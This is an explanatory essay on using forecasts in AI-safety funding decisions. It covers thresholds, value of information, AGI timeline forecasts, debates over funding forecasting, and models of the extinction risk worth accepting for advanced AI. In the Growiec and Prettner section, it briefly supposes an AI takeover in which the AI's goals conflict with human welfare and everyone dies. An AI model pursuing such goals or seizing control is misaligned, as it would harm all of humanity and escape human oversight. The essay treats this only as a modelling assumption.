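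Over six months the movement is probably smaller. The institute asked each model for a forecast that assumed AI capabilities would reach the upper quartile of the model's own forecast for March 2027, a level to which it had given a one in four chance of being exceeded. The models' forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 then rose by a factor of 1.42. If news of slower AI progress lowered the donor's 15 percent forecast by the same factor, it would fall to 10.6 percent, and the campaign would still be slightly better. Halving it to 7.5 percent would change the grant. This comparison is crude because it applies a ratio for 2030 to a forecast with a different period, but it is better than a guess.

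### Current forecasts of the arrival date

Forecasts of when AI will arrive differ more visibly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

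In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047. These dates exclude the 20 percent chance that the panel doesn't agree by then, so the overall chance by 2050 is closer to 40 percent than 50.

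Public forecasting sites have been giving earlier dates for AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a combined forecast from two of them, Metaculus and Manifold, that gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030.

The AI Futures Project itself now expects it even sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

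Differences in definition explain little of the gap between 2028 and 2050. An AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would meet most of the panel's criteria, unless it cost too much to run. Timing may explain more, because the panel answered half a year before the November forecast, which relies heavily on new evidence.

The AI Futures Project has also published how its members' forecasts have changed. The table shows two of its forecasters' median dates, Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's, for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The data come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and, for the last row, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

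| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast shifted later by more than three years during 2025, then earlier by about a year and a half within three months. The podcast host Rob Wiblin describes forecasts across the AI world shortening in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and lengthening again in the second half of the year.

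If a choice depends on whether Kokotajlo's median is before or after the start of 2029, it would have changed once during 2025 and probably changed back in November 2026. If the threshold were 2040 instead, the choice would have stayed the same throughout.

The forecasters' confidence was a poor guide to how much their forecasts would change. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project compared three ways of predicting when AI would automate coding, based on the length of tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident.

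Less than three months later METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. METR wouldn't be surprised by any overall rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one, so the forecast could easily move back toward its earlier value.

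More data doesn't always narrow a forecast, either. When a reader asked whether another year of evidence should reduce uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average but could easily do the opposite. If AI appears to be further off, the remaining probability spreads over more years.

Large panels' forecasts move less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters twice, over nine months from summer 2025, how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The question wasn't about dates, but the answers suggest that a donor who follows the whole panel will change course less often than one who follows Kokotajlo.

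### All inputs together

One-way and two-way analyses hold most inputs fixed. To vary them all at once, an analyst gives each input a range and says how likely each value is. A computer then repeatedly draws a complete set of values at random and finds the best option for that set. The result is the share of draws in which each option is best. *Screening and Rapid Molecular Diagnosis of Tuberculosis in Prisons* used 10,000 draws, and *State-transition and simulation-based modeling approaches for simulating the progression of dental caries*, a review of tooth-decay models, gives 1,000 to 10,000 as typical. *A Computationally Efficient Method for Probabilistic Parameter Threshold Analysis* (Pieters, Strong and colleagues, 2020) offers a faster way to find a threshold while the other inputs vary.

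The donor can do a small version by hand. Let three of the inputs take three equally likely values each:

- 7.5, 15 or 30 percent for the catastrophe probability.
- 0.00005, 0.0001 or 0.0002 for the effect of research, s.
- 1, 2 or 4 units for the cost of a pause, D.

That makes 27 combinations. The campaign is the better choice in 15 of them and the research in 12, so the choice is much less secure than it looked from comparing a forecast of 15 percent with a threshold of 10 percent.

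A donor who follows expected value should choose between the grants by their average result and use the share of wins to see how easily the choice could be wrong. The share ignores how much each option wins by. Averaged over the 27 cases, the campaign is ahead by 0.9 thousandths of a unit. If the highest cost of a pause is 7 units instead of 4, the campaign still wins in 14 cases, but the research is better on average by 0.1 thousandths, because the few cases with a very costly pause outweigh the many in which the campaign is slightly better.

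### Inputs that share a cause

The 27 cases assume that p, s and D vary independently, so a high risk of catastrophe is equally likely with effective or ineffective research. But evidence that alignment is hard can raise p and lower s together, which changes both the forecast and the threshold.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty. The study of drugs for high blood pressure in the lungs took its estimates for several drugs from one analysis, so their errors might be correlated. The strength of that correlation was unknown, and drawing each estimate separately could have misrepresented the uncertainty, so the study varied a combined figure. *Health-economic evaluation of an AI-powered decision support system for anemia management* instead builds an assumed correlation into its random draws.

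The donor can link the inputs by pairing their values. In the table's middle column, a catastrophe probability of 30 percent always comes with the lowest value of s, and 7.5 percent with the highest. In the right-hand column, the fraction of the risk that a pause removes, r, follows the same pattern, falling from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15 as the catastrophe probability rises. The entries show how often the campaign wins.

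| Catastrophe probability | All independent | s falls as p rises | s and r both fall as p rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 2 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 15% | 5 of 9 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 30% | 8 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| All cases | 15 of 27 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

The campaign's overall share is 56 percent in both of the first two columns, but the forecast matters more when s falls as the danger rises. The research is then always the better choice at 7.5 percent, and the campaign always is at 30 percent. When r falls too, the forecast stops mattering, because r and s both halve each time the danger doubles and the risk each grant removes stays the same. The choice then depends only on the cost of a pause.

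Which pattern is more realistic depends on how a pause helps. If it mainly stops companies from building dangerous systems, it may work just as well when alignment is hard, and the middle column applies. If extra time helps only to the extent that researchers use it to develop protections, as in Gan's model, r falls along with s.

The speed of AI progress is another shared cause. Optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. Faster progress probably also leaves less time for safety research to produce results.

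A donor can allow for this by asking for a forecast in each scenario and setting the other inputs separately for each. Suppose r and s both halve if progress is rapid and double if it is slow. The threshold is then 20 percent with rapid progress and 5 percent with slow. The panel's median forecasts for 2100 are 10 and 2 percent, so a donor who accepts them should fund the research in both scenarios.

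## Calculating what a sharper forecast is worth

A donor can work out what a better forecast would be worth before paying for it. The value of information is the expected value of the best choice after seeing the information, minus the expected value of the best choice now. The donor only needs to know how likely each possible forecast is and which grant they would make in response.

### The formula

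In the running example, the campaign's lead over the research is 0.02p − 0.002 units, which is the same as 0.02 × (p − 0.10). Any two options whose values change in a straight line with p can be compared in this form:

Lead of the first option = b(p − p*)

Here p* is the threshold and b is the rate at which the lead grows as p rises.

Suppose the donor's present estimate is above the threshold, so without further information the money goes to the campaign. A forecaster then supplies a new estimate. If it is still above the threshold, the donor funds the campaign anyway and has gained nothing. If it is below, the donor switches to the research and avoids a loss of b × (p* − new estimate). Averaging over everything the forecaster might report gives

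Value of information = b × average of max(p* − new estimate, 0)

For a donor who starts above the threshold, a sharper forecast is worth b times the expected shortfall of the new estimate below the threshold, counting any estimate above it as zero shortfall. For a donor who starts below the threshold, the formula uses the expected excess above it instead. If no possible new estimate crosses the threshold, the forecast is worth nothing. Both formulas require the possible new estimates to average out to the present one.

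A shortfall can't be negative, so neither can the value of information. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) proves this for any number of options. Plotted against p, each option's expected value is a straight line. Someone who always picks the best option gets the highest line at each value of p, and the path this traces can only bend upwards. Spreading estimates further around the same average therefore never lowers the expected value. The bends are the thresholds, so a spread that stays between two adjacent thresholds adds nothing.

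The proof assumes that people can turn a probability into the right choice without effort. Gans finds that when this takes a lot of effort, a tool with the user's preferences built in can serve the user better than one that gives only a probability.

### What the donor should pay

Suppose the donor's current estimate is 20 percent, and a research team offers a study that will change the estimate to 5 percent, keep it at 20 or raise it to 35, each equally likely. Only an estimate of 5 percent would change the grant. That estimate is 5 points below the threshold and has a one-in-three chance, so the study is worth 0.02 × 0.05 / 3, or about 0.00033 units.

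To put this in money, the donor needs a price for a unit. At 20 percent, the research grant is worth 0.002 units. If that grant is $10 million, a unit costs $5 billion and the study is worth about $1.7 million, a sixth of the grant. (A donor who would put any spare money into the campaign should halve this, because at 20 percent the campaign buys twice as much.)

A second study that could only produce estimates between 12 and 28 percent would be worth nothing to this donor, however good the work. Six months of ordinary news may be worth similarly little, since the factor of 1.42 from the AI models' forecasts would move a 20 percent estimate only to about 14 or 28 percent.

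No forecast can be worth more to the donor than knowing for certain whether a catastrophe would come. Four times in five, the answer would be no, and the donor would avoid the 0.002 units of harm that the campaign would have done. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.0016 units, or $8 million, so the donor can turn down a $10 million forecasting project without further calculation. The study with results of 5, 20 and 35 percent is unusually informative, but it is worth about a fifth of that maximum.

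These figures assume there are only two grants to choose from. The global health charity from the earlier example is worth 0.0025 units whatever happens, and it beats the campaign below 15 percent. Adding the charity to the list makes the first study worth 0.001 units, three times as much as before. The second study, which was worthless before, is worth 0.0003 units if its possible results are 12, 20 and 28 percent, each equally likely. So a donor should check for missing options before deciding that a forecast is useless.

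### Close to the threshold

A donor at 10.5 percent can gain very little from a new forecast, even one that has an even chance of changing the grant. If the new estimate is equally likely to be 9.5 or 11.5 percent, the donor switches to the research grant half the time, but at 9.5 percent the research is ahead by only 0.0001 units. The table compares this case with the others, for a donor who has only the two grants.

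| Present estimate | Possible new estimates | Chance that the grant changes | Value in thousandths of a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12, 20 or 28% | None | 0 |
| 10.5% | 9.5 or 11.5% | 1 in 2 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 5, 20 or 35% | 1 in 3 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0 or 100% | 4 in 5 | 1.6 |

The forecast in the second row changes the grant more often than the one in the third but is worth less than a sixth as much, so counting changed decisions is a poor way to measure a forecast's value.

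If the size of the movement stays the same, a forecast is worth more to a donor whose estimate is closer to the threshold. A forecast that will move the estimate 5 points up or down is worth 0.0005 units to a donor at 10 percent, 0.0003 to one at 12 percent, and nothing to one at 15 percent or above.

### Budgets and other choices of degree

A large funder can divide the $10 million between the campaign and the research. Suppose the chance of a pause and the effect of the research each rise with the square root of the money spent on them. Then any change in p, however small, changes the best division. The table shows the best share for the campaign at different values of p, and what a funder loses by keeping the share that is best when p is 20 percent.

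| Catastrophe probability | Best share for the campaign | Value lost by staying at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | None |
| 18% | 78% | 0.03% |
| 15% | 74% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 0% | More than all of it |

Small errors do little harm because, at the best division, the last dollar does equal good in both places, so moving a few dollars from one to the other changes almost nothing. For small errors, the loss grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. But at 5 percent the campaign does harm, and a funder who makes the large error of giving it 80 percent of the money does worse than one who spends nothing.

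A forecast with possible results of 12, 20 and 28 percent was worth nothing to the donor with two grants, but it is worth about 0.000014 units to this funder, or roughly $70,000 on a budget of $10 million. A better forecast would always change the budget a little, but that alone is a weak reason to buy one.

### Whether better dates change what people should do

People who work on AI have argued for years about whether forecasting is worth the effort it gets. *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (Brundage, 2022) makes the best-known case that it isn't. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, thought that most of what needed doing was the same for any reasonable arrival date. This work included better risk assessment, serious regulation, basic safety research, and getting capable people into companies and governments. He accepted that AGI in one year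 and AGI in a hundred would call for different actions.

Brundage also cites his own experience, though he admits that it is weak evidence. He and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but being right didn't help them prepare very much, because the work depended on examining particular systems and being present when decisions came up.

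Supporters of an indefinite pause can argue that a new forecast can't change what they do, because they want the same policy whether AGI is two years away or twenty. They can also point out that people misuse forecasts. Someone who treats a median forecast as a deadline may drop a project that would have done most of its good in 2029, then spend months finding a faster one that turns out to be worse.

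Several readers who replied to Brundage described narrower choices. One said that about once a week, a conversation about careers or community strategy depended on timelines. Shorter timelines favour technical research over policy, because people contribute earlier in a technical career. A safety researcher would scale up today's most promising methods if there were 5 years left, look for new concepts if there were 10, and spend more time mentoring and clarifying the problem if there were 20. The researcher guessed that a quarter to a half of AI safety researchers were in the same position, but thought that the difference between 20 and 25 years hardly mattered.

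Another reader pointed to projects that could use up nearly all of a movement's money, such as funding a preferred AI company. If AGI is twice as likely to arrive within ten years, it is worth paying twice as much for a result that matters only if AGI arrives by then. Brundage doubted that such projects were quite as sensitive to timelines as they looked, but said he would mention them as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the post.

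Both sides can be right because they are discussing different decisions. "Start serious regulation" is a goal that holds over a very wide range of dates. A student's choice between a policy degree and a research job does have a threshold, which may well be between 5 and 20 years.

The differences between forecasts have also become harder to ignore. In 2022, one reader said he cared much less about whether the chance of AGI by 2050 was one-third or two-thirds than about whether it was 1 or 10 percent. Another asked him about the difference between a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 50 percent chance by 2027. The forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project are now about that far apart.

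### Forecasts that persuade other people

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024), Brundage wrote that he had changed his mind about forecasting. He still thought many of the right policies were fairly independent of the exact date. But he had come to believe that most policymakers won't act unless they see the situation as urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is. He gave the example of COVID, which followed many warnings about pandemic preparedness.

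This argument differs from the one Brundage had rejected. A forecast may be worth nothing to him, because his estimate is far above his threshold, but worth a lot to a minister whose estimate is just below their own threshold. To calculate the forecast's value for persuading the minister, the analyst has to put the minister's estimate and threshold into the formula.

A study meant to persuade a minister of a risk may be more likely to reassure them. Suppose the minister's estimate is 5 percent and the threshold is 10 percent. If a study can only move the estimate to 12 percent or to 2 percent, the chance of the higher result is 3 in 10, so the study will probably leave the minister less worried. An advocate who would publish only the alarming result is not offering a fair forecast, and a minister who suspects this should discount it.

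The evidence that forecasts persuade people is thin. One reader who replied to Brundage in 2022 knew people who took AI risk much more seriously after reading about timelines than after reading about alignment. Brundage argued at the time that people who were still unconvinced were unlikely to be moved by slightly more and better evidence of the same kind. After changing his mind, he still thought that policy might move slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous.

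### Many users with different thresholds

A published forecast serves many people, who may differ in how much risk they can accept. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) study this problem for Indian farmers deciding when to plant, in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. A crop may fail if a farmer plants during early rain and a dry spell follows. A 30 percent chance of such a false start may be too high for a family that lives off its harvest, but acceptable to one with a secure income from other work.

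The forecaster doesn't know each farmer's circumstances, so can't tell everyone what to do. "The rains won't start in the next two weeks" may be the right message for only one of the two families. Aitken and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated probability leads to better outcomes than a yes-or-no message derived from it. Probabilities are well calibrated if events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry used the team's forecasts to send weekly probabilities to 38 million farmers.

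By the same reasoning, an AI forecast that looks worthless to one donor can have value across many. Suppose 100 donors have the same b and the same estimate of 20 percent, but their thresholds are evenly spaced between zero and 100 percent. A study that could return 12, 20 or 28 percent is worth nothing to 84 of them, including the donor whose threshold is 10 percent. It is worth something to the 16 whose thresholds lie between 12 and 28 percent. Their combined gains are about 0.0043 units, slightly more than the whole campaign grant is worth at 20 percent.

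Assuming evenly spaced thresholds favors the study. People who fund AI safety may well have thresholds of 1 percent or lower. If everyone who reads a forecast has a threshold below 12 percent, the study is worth nothing to any of them, however many there are. The argument works best when the readers are varied, for instance when governments, companies and donors all use the forecasts.

The monsoon work also shows that a forecast should be compared with what its users would otherwise believe. In one region of India, the historical record alone gives a 9 percent chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. A farmer who can see that they haven't started by then should put the chance at 42 percent, and would be worse informed after adopting the 9 percent figure. A donor who has followed AI closely should be equally careful about adopting the median forecast of a panel that answered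 before the latest models came out.

Aitken and colleagues recommend judging whether a forecast is useful by checking if farmers change their decisions, and they warn against relying on one season's yields or profits. A farmer may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed that produces less in a normal year, so a lower yield doesn't show that the forecast was bad. If farmers understand the forecast correctly, a changed decision shows that it has some value, but not how much.

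The comparison with AI has a serious weakness, because the proof requires a well-calibrated forecast. The monsoon team could check their forecasts against decades of past seasons, but nobody can check forecasts of an AI catastrophe that way.

### The 2026 argument over funding

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026) judges the whole field by whether forecasts have changed decisions. Its author was the top-ranked forecaster for about a year on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. He estimates that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, have spent close to $100 million on forecasting. He argues that this much money should have produced forecasts that led to demonstrably better decisions, but he sees hardly any. He thinks the funding continues because forecasting is fun and has become part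 of the movement's culture.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work has informed very important decisions, but that most of the details are confidential, though the institute has shown them to its funders. He can discuss one case, in which the institute's forecasts partly inspired a funder's call for proposals to build better AI benchmarks. He also says that many people choose careers based on AI timelines, and argues that philanthropists and governments spending billions of dollars on AI policy can reasonably spend a small fraction of that on better forecasts. He admits he is uncertain whether the research will have enough impact.

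His reply shows that people use forecasts, which the critic doesn't concede. But as another commenter in the discussion objected, it doesn't show that the forecasts led them to better choices. Confidential evidence may be excellent, but outsiders can't evaluate it, and the institute has an obvious stake in the answer.

A reader with ties to the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, is confident that organisations with combined spending of more than $100 billion a year are interested in forecasts. She expects that most of them won't do anything substantial with the forecasts. She suggested asking what share of each organisation's spending the forecasts inform, and how much they change it. She knew of no randomised trial on the question, but was working on one.

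Her two questions allow a rough break-even calculation. The study with results of 5, 20 and 35 percent was worth a sixth of the donor's grant. If every forecast were that useful, $100 million of forecasting would pay for itself by informing about $600 million of grants, a small sum compared with $100 billion a year. But if most forecasts are like the study with results between 12 and 28 percent, and the decisions are like the donor's, those forecasts would not be worth their cost, however much spending they informed.

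Some forecasting isn't mainly for making decisions. One yearly survey of AI forecasts is meant to establish how fast AI is moving compared with what people expected, and to identify who forecasts well. One of the people behind it explained this on LessWrong, the discussion site where *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* also appeared. He said the survey isn't meant to produce predictions that are directly useful for important decisions, and he thought it was only just worth running again in 2026, even though it took him just 18 hours to set up. So far it hasn't done much to settle whom to trust about when AGI will arrive, because people who expected it before 2030 and people who expected it later made about equally accurate predictions.

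### Finding questions worth asking

If most AI forecasts are worth little, poorly chosen questions may be part of the reason. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find better questions for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, and asked each for events that would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each event had to be plausible, with a probability of at least 10 percent. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

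Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how high they would put the extinction risk if it happened and if it didn't. From these estimates, the team calculated how far the answer to each question would shift a forecaster's belief on average. The team compared 13 of its questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10.

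Among questions that will be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as those from forecasting sites, a statistically significant difference. For questions with dates between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that result wasn't significant. Neither ratio is precise, because both rest on quick judgements by only eight forecasters about very small probabilities. The comparison is also a little unfair to the forecasting sites, whose users often pick questions because they matter in themselves, not because they give clues about extinction.

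Answering even the best questions would resolve only a small part of the uncertainty. The top question, about whether AI will cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response, reached 6.3 percent of the maximum possible score. The best of the popular questions reached 0.28 percent. The answer to the top question may also come too late for a donor who has to choose a grant this year. The runner-up, at 3.6 percent, is more practical. It is about whether, by 2030, AI systems will do things like freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's people for over a year.

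McCaslin and colleagues call their measure the "value of information", but it measures expected change in belief and doesn't involve a decision. It can therefore rank questions in the opposite order from their value to a decision-maker. Suppose the donor, whose estimate is 20 percent and whose threshold is 10 percent, sees a 1 in 10 chance of an AI disaster. The disaster would raise the estimate to 47 percent, and its absence would lower it to 17 percent. Finding out whether the disaster happens would move the estimate by 5.4 percentage points on average, but it is worth nothing to the donor, who would fund the campaign either way.

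A second question has a 1 in 10 chance of producing a result reassuring enough to lower the estimate to 2 percent. Otherwise, the estimate would rise to 22 percent. The estimate would move by only 3.6 points on average, but the question is worth 0.00016 units, or about $800,000. A donor who already favours the campaign should therefore pay for evidence that might be reassuring, and one who favours the research should look for evidence that might be alarming.

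## The extinction risk at which building advanced AI stops being worthwhile

In the donor's example, a pause did one fiftieth as much harm as a catastrophe. That ratio may be reasonable for a pause of a few years, but giving up advanced AI permanently would mean losing all its potential benefits. Philosophers and economists have tried to work out how large a risk of human extinction those benefits would justify. Their thresholds for building advanced AI rather than never building it range from about 0.001 percent to about 97 percent.

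The range comes from different assumptions about what people would gain from AI, how much an extra dollar is worth to someone who is already rich, and whether future generations count.

### Longer lives for people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom spent years warning that AI could cause human extinction, so his conclusions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) shocked some of his readers. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. Bostrom asks which choice about building it would give people now alive the longest lives.

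The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could stop ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

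so x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The general formula allows for other death rates and for changes in the quality of life. Let m0 be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m1 the rate after a successful launch. Let q0 and q1 be the value of a year of life in each case. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so the two options are worth q0/m0 and (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is better when

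x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

The table gives Bostrom's thresholds for two life expectancies and three levels of quality.

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Same quality | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row is for an AI that improves medicine but can't stop ageing. Most of the difference between the rows remains even if stopping ageing is unlikely. With a 10 percent chance of 1,400 years and a 90 percent chance of 60, the average is 194 years, which puts the threshold at 79 percent.

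Most of those 1,400 years are far away, and people may care less about distant years than near ones. Bostrom's appendix adds a yearly discount rate to both death rates in the formula. At 3 percent a year, the threshold for the 1,400-year case falls from 97 to 44 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 72 percent.

People may also value each extra year less when they already have many to look forward to. Bostrom uses a typical estimate of this effect from health economics, which lowers the threshold from 72 percent to about 61 percent. Someone who fits that estimate is rather bold and would risk immediate death for a 60 percent chance of doubling their remaining (discounted) life. For someone who insists on a 90 percent chance, the threshold is only about 18 percent.

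Even people who care only about their own lives will have different thresholds. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. A person with 10 years left gains by accepting any risk up to 67 percent, but a person with 60 years left gains only if the risk is below 25 percent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure.

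### Whether a longer average life is enough

The same arithmetic would favour killing 95 percent of people at random if the rest could then live for 1,400 years, because the average life would rise from 40 years to 70. Bostrom notes that his probability of extinction can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so his formula treats this massacre the same as a 95 percent chance that everyone dies. If anything, launching AI at that risk is worse than the massacre, because survivors of a massacre could rebuild.

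Few people would accept the massacre, so the 97 percent can't be a threshold for what is morally acceptable. Bostrom claims only that accepting such a risk would raise life expectancy. He writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and in his preface to the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors.

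Those qualifications don't satisfy the mathematician Olle Häggström, who argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he leaves for later, especially when policymakers may take his numbers literally. Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. If the average person were asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he writes, they wouldn't say 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent, but would think the question was mad.

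He offers no survey to support this, but he may well be right. If so, the formula needs different inputs. A person who won't accept even a 1 percent risk for a much longer life must care about something besides how long they live, or place very little value on the extra years.

Häggström's other objection is that nobody has asked for people's consent. Requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes too far, but he considers consent from a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable condition. Changing the inputs to a threshold calculation can't meet this objection, because showing that a gamble is good for people on average doesn't give anyone the right to take it for them.

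### Counting future generations

Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who could live in the future, but here he deliberately leaves them out. A rough calculation shows how much difference they could make. Suppose that humanity would last another N years at its present size without superintelligence. That is N years of life for each person alive today. Suppose a successful launch adds 1,360 years to each present life, on top of those N years, and does nothing for later generations. The threshold is then

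1,360 / (N + 1,360)

which is 12 percent if humanity would last 10,000 years and 0.14 percent if it would last a million.

The threshold depends on the assumption that later generations gain nothing. If superintelligence made every future life twice as good, the threshold would be at least 50 percent, however long humanity would last. If it made them 10 percent better, the threshold could be as low as 9 percent. So a person who counts future generations also has to judge how AI would affect their lives.

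That person would also lose little by waiting a few decades while researchers made AI safer. Never building AI is therefore a poor alternative to compare with building it now, although these thresholds rest on that comparison. Bostrom himself often favours a short delay once he includes that option.

### Higher incomes and the value of a year of life

Economists have mostly measured the benefits of AI in income. The simplest model is in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. Society chooses how many years, T, to use an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption (what people spend on goods and services) by a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT) and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth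 and danger come at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates v from the value of a statistical life, the sum that regulators use to value small reductions in the risk of death, added up to one expected death avoided. In the United States, that is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Consumption is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

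Jones sets g at 10 percent, about five times the historical growth rate in the United States. The threshold for starting to use the AI is then 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. He tries annual risks of 1 and 2 percent, which he admits are "completely made up", and finds that society should never start at 2 percent.

At an annual risk of 1 percent, society should start, then stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. When risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The table shows Jones's results for this level of risk.

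| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The last column gives the risk at which society should stop, which is lower than the threshold for choosing the whole programme over nothing. At a risk aversion of 1, multiplying consumption by 55 raises utility from 6 to 10 on Jones's scale, which would justify a risk of up to 40 percent. At a risk aversion of 2, the utility gain is smaller and would justify a risk of up to 5.7 percent.

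Population and the discount rate cancel in this model, because everyone who would lose from extinction would also gain from the growth. The acceptable risk therefore depends on present incomes but not on future generations. At a risk aversion of 2, someone with half the average American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and should accept a starting risk of up to 4 percent a year. Someone with twice the average should accept less than 0.8 percent.

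Jones also considers the chance that AI will help people live longer. He finds that large extinction risks can then be acceptable even at high risk aversion, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra spending does. This largely explains Bostrom's 97 percent. Bostrom's model weighs the years of life people could lose against the years they could gain, and people who already have plenty of money may still want more time.

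### Why a little more risk aversion changes the answer so much

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question for a social planner who wants the best outcome for humanity. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. With one, AI makes all the important decisions, and growth rises to 30 percent a year in their main example. But with probability p, the AI's goals conflict with human welfare and everyone dies at once.

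Let W0 be total welfare without the takeover and WA total welfare with an AI that stays on humanity's side. Extinction has a value of zero, so the planner should accept the takeover if (1 − p) × WA is greater than W0. The threshold is

p* = 1 − W0/WA

With a discount rate of 3 percent, it falls very steeply as risk aversion rises.

| Risk aversion | Extinction risk at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
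| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(One passage in the paper gives the third figure as "0.0028%". The paper's table has 0.0028 as a proportion, which is 0.28 percent, and the discussion at the end uses the correct figure.)

The drop comes from bounded utility. Growiec and Prettner give consumption C the utility

u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ is risk aversion. If θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, which has no upper limit, so enough growth can compensate for a large risk. If θ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. At 0.7, utility grows faster than the discount rate shrinks it, so the value of success is infinite and the planner should take almost any gamble. That is a good reason to distrust the formula at such low values.

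How much a planner should risk for unlimited wealth depends on how close people already are to the limit. Set today's consumption at 1, so that v is today's utility, as in Jones's model. The limit is then higher than today's utility by 1/(θ − 1). Even infinite wealth tomorrow, compared with staying at today's consumption forever, can't justify a risk above

1 / (1 + v × (θ − 1))

If v is 6, as in Jones, this ceiling is 25 percent when risk aversion is 1.5 and 14 percent when it is 2. Growiec and Prettner's thresholds are far lower, so their planner must value a year of life much more highly.

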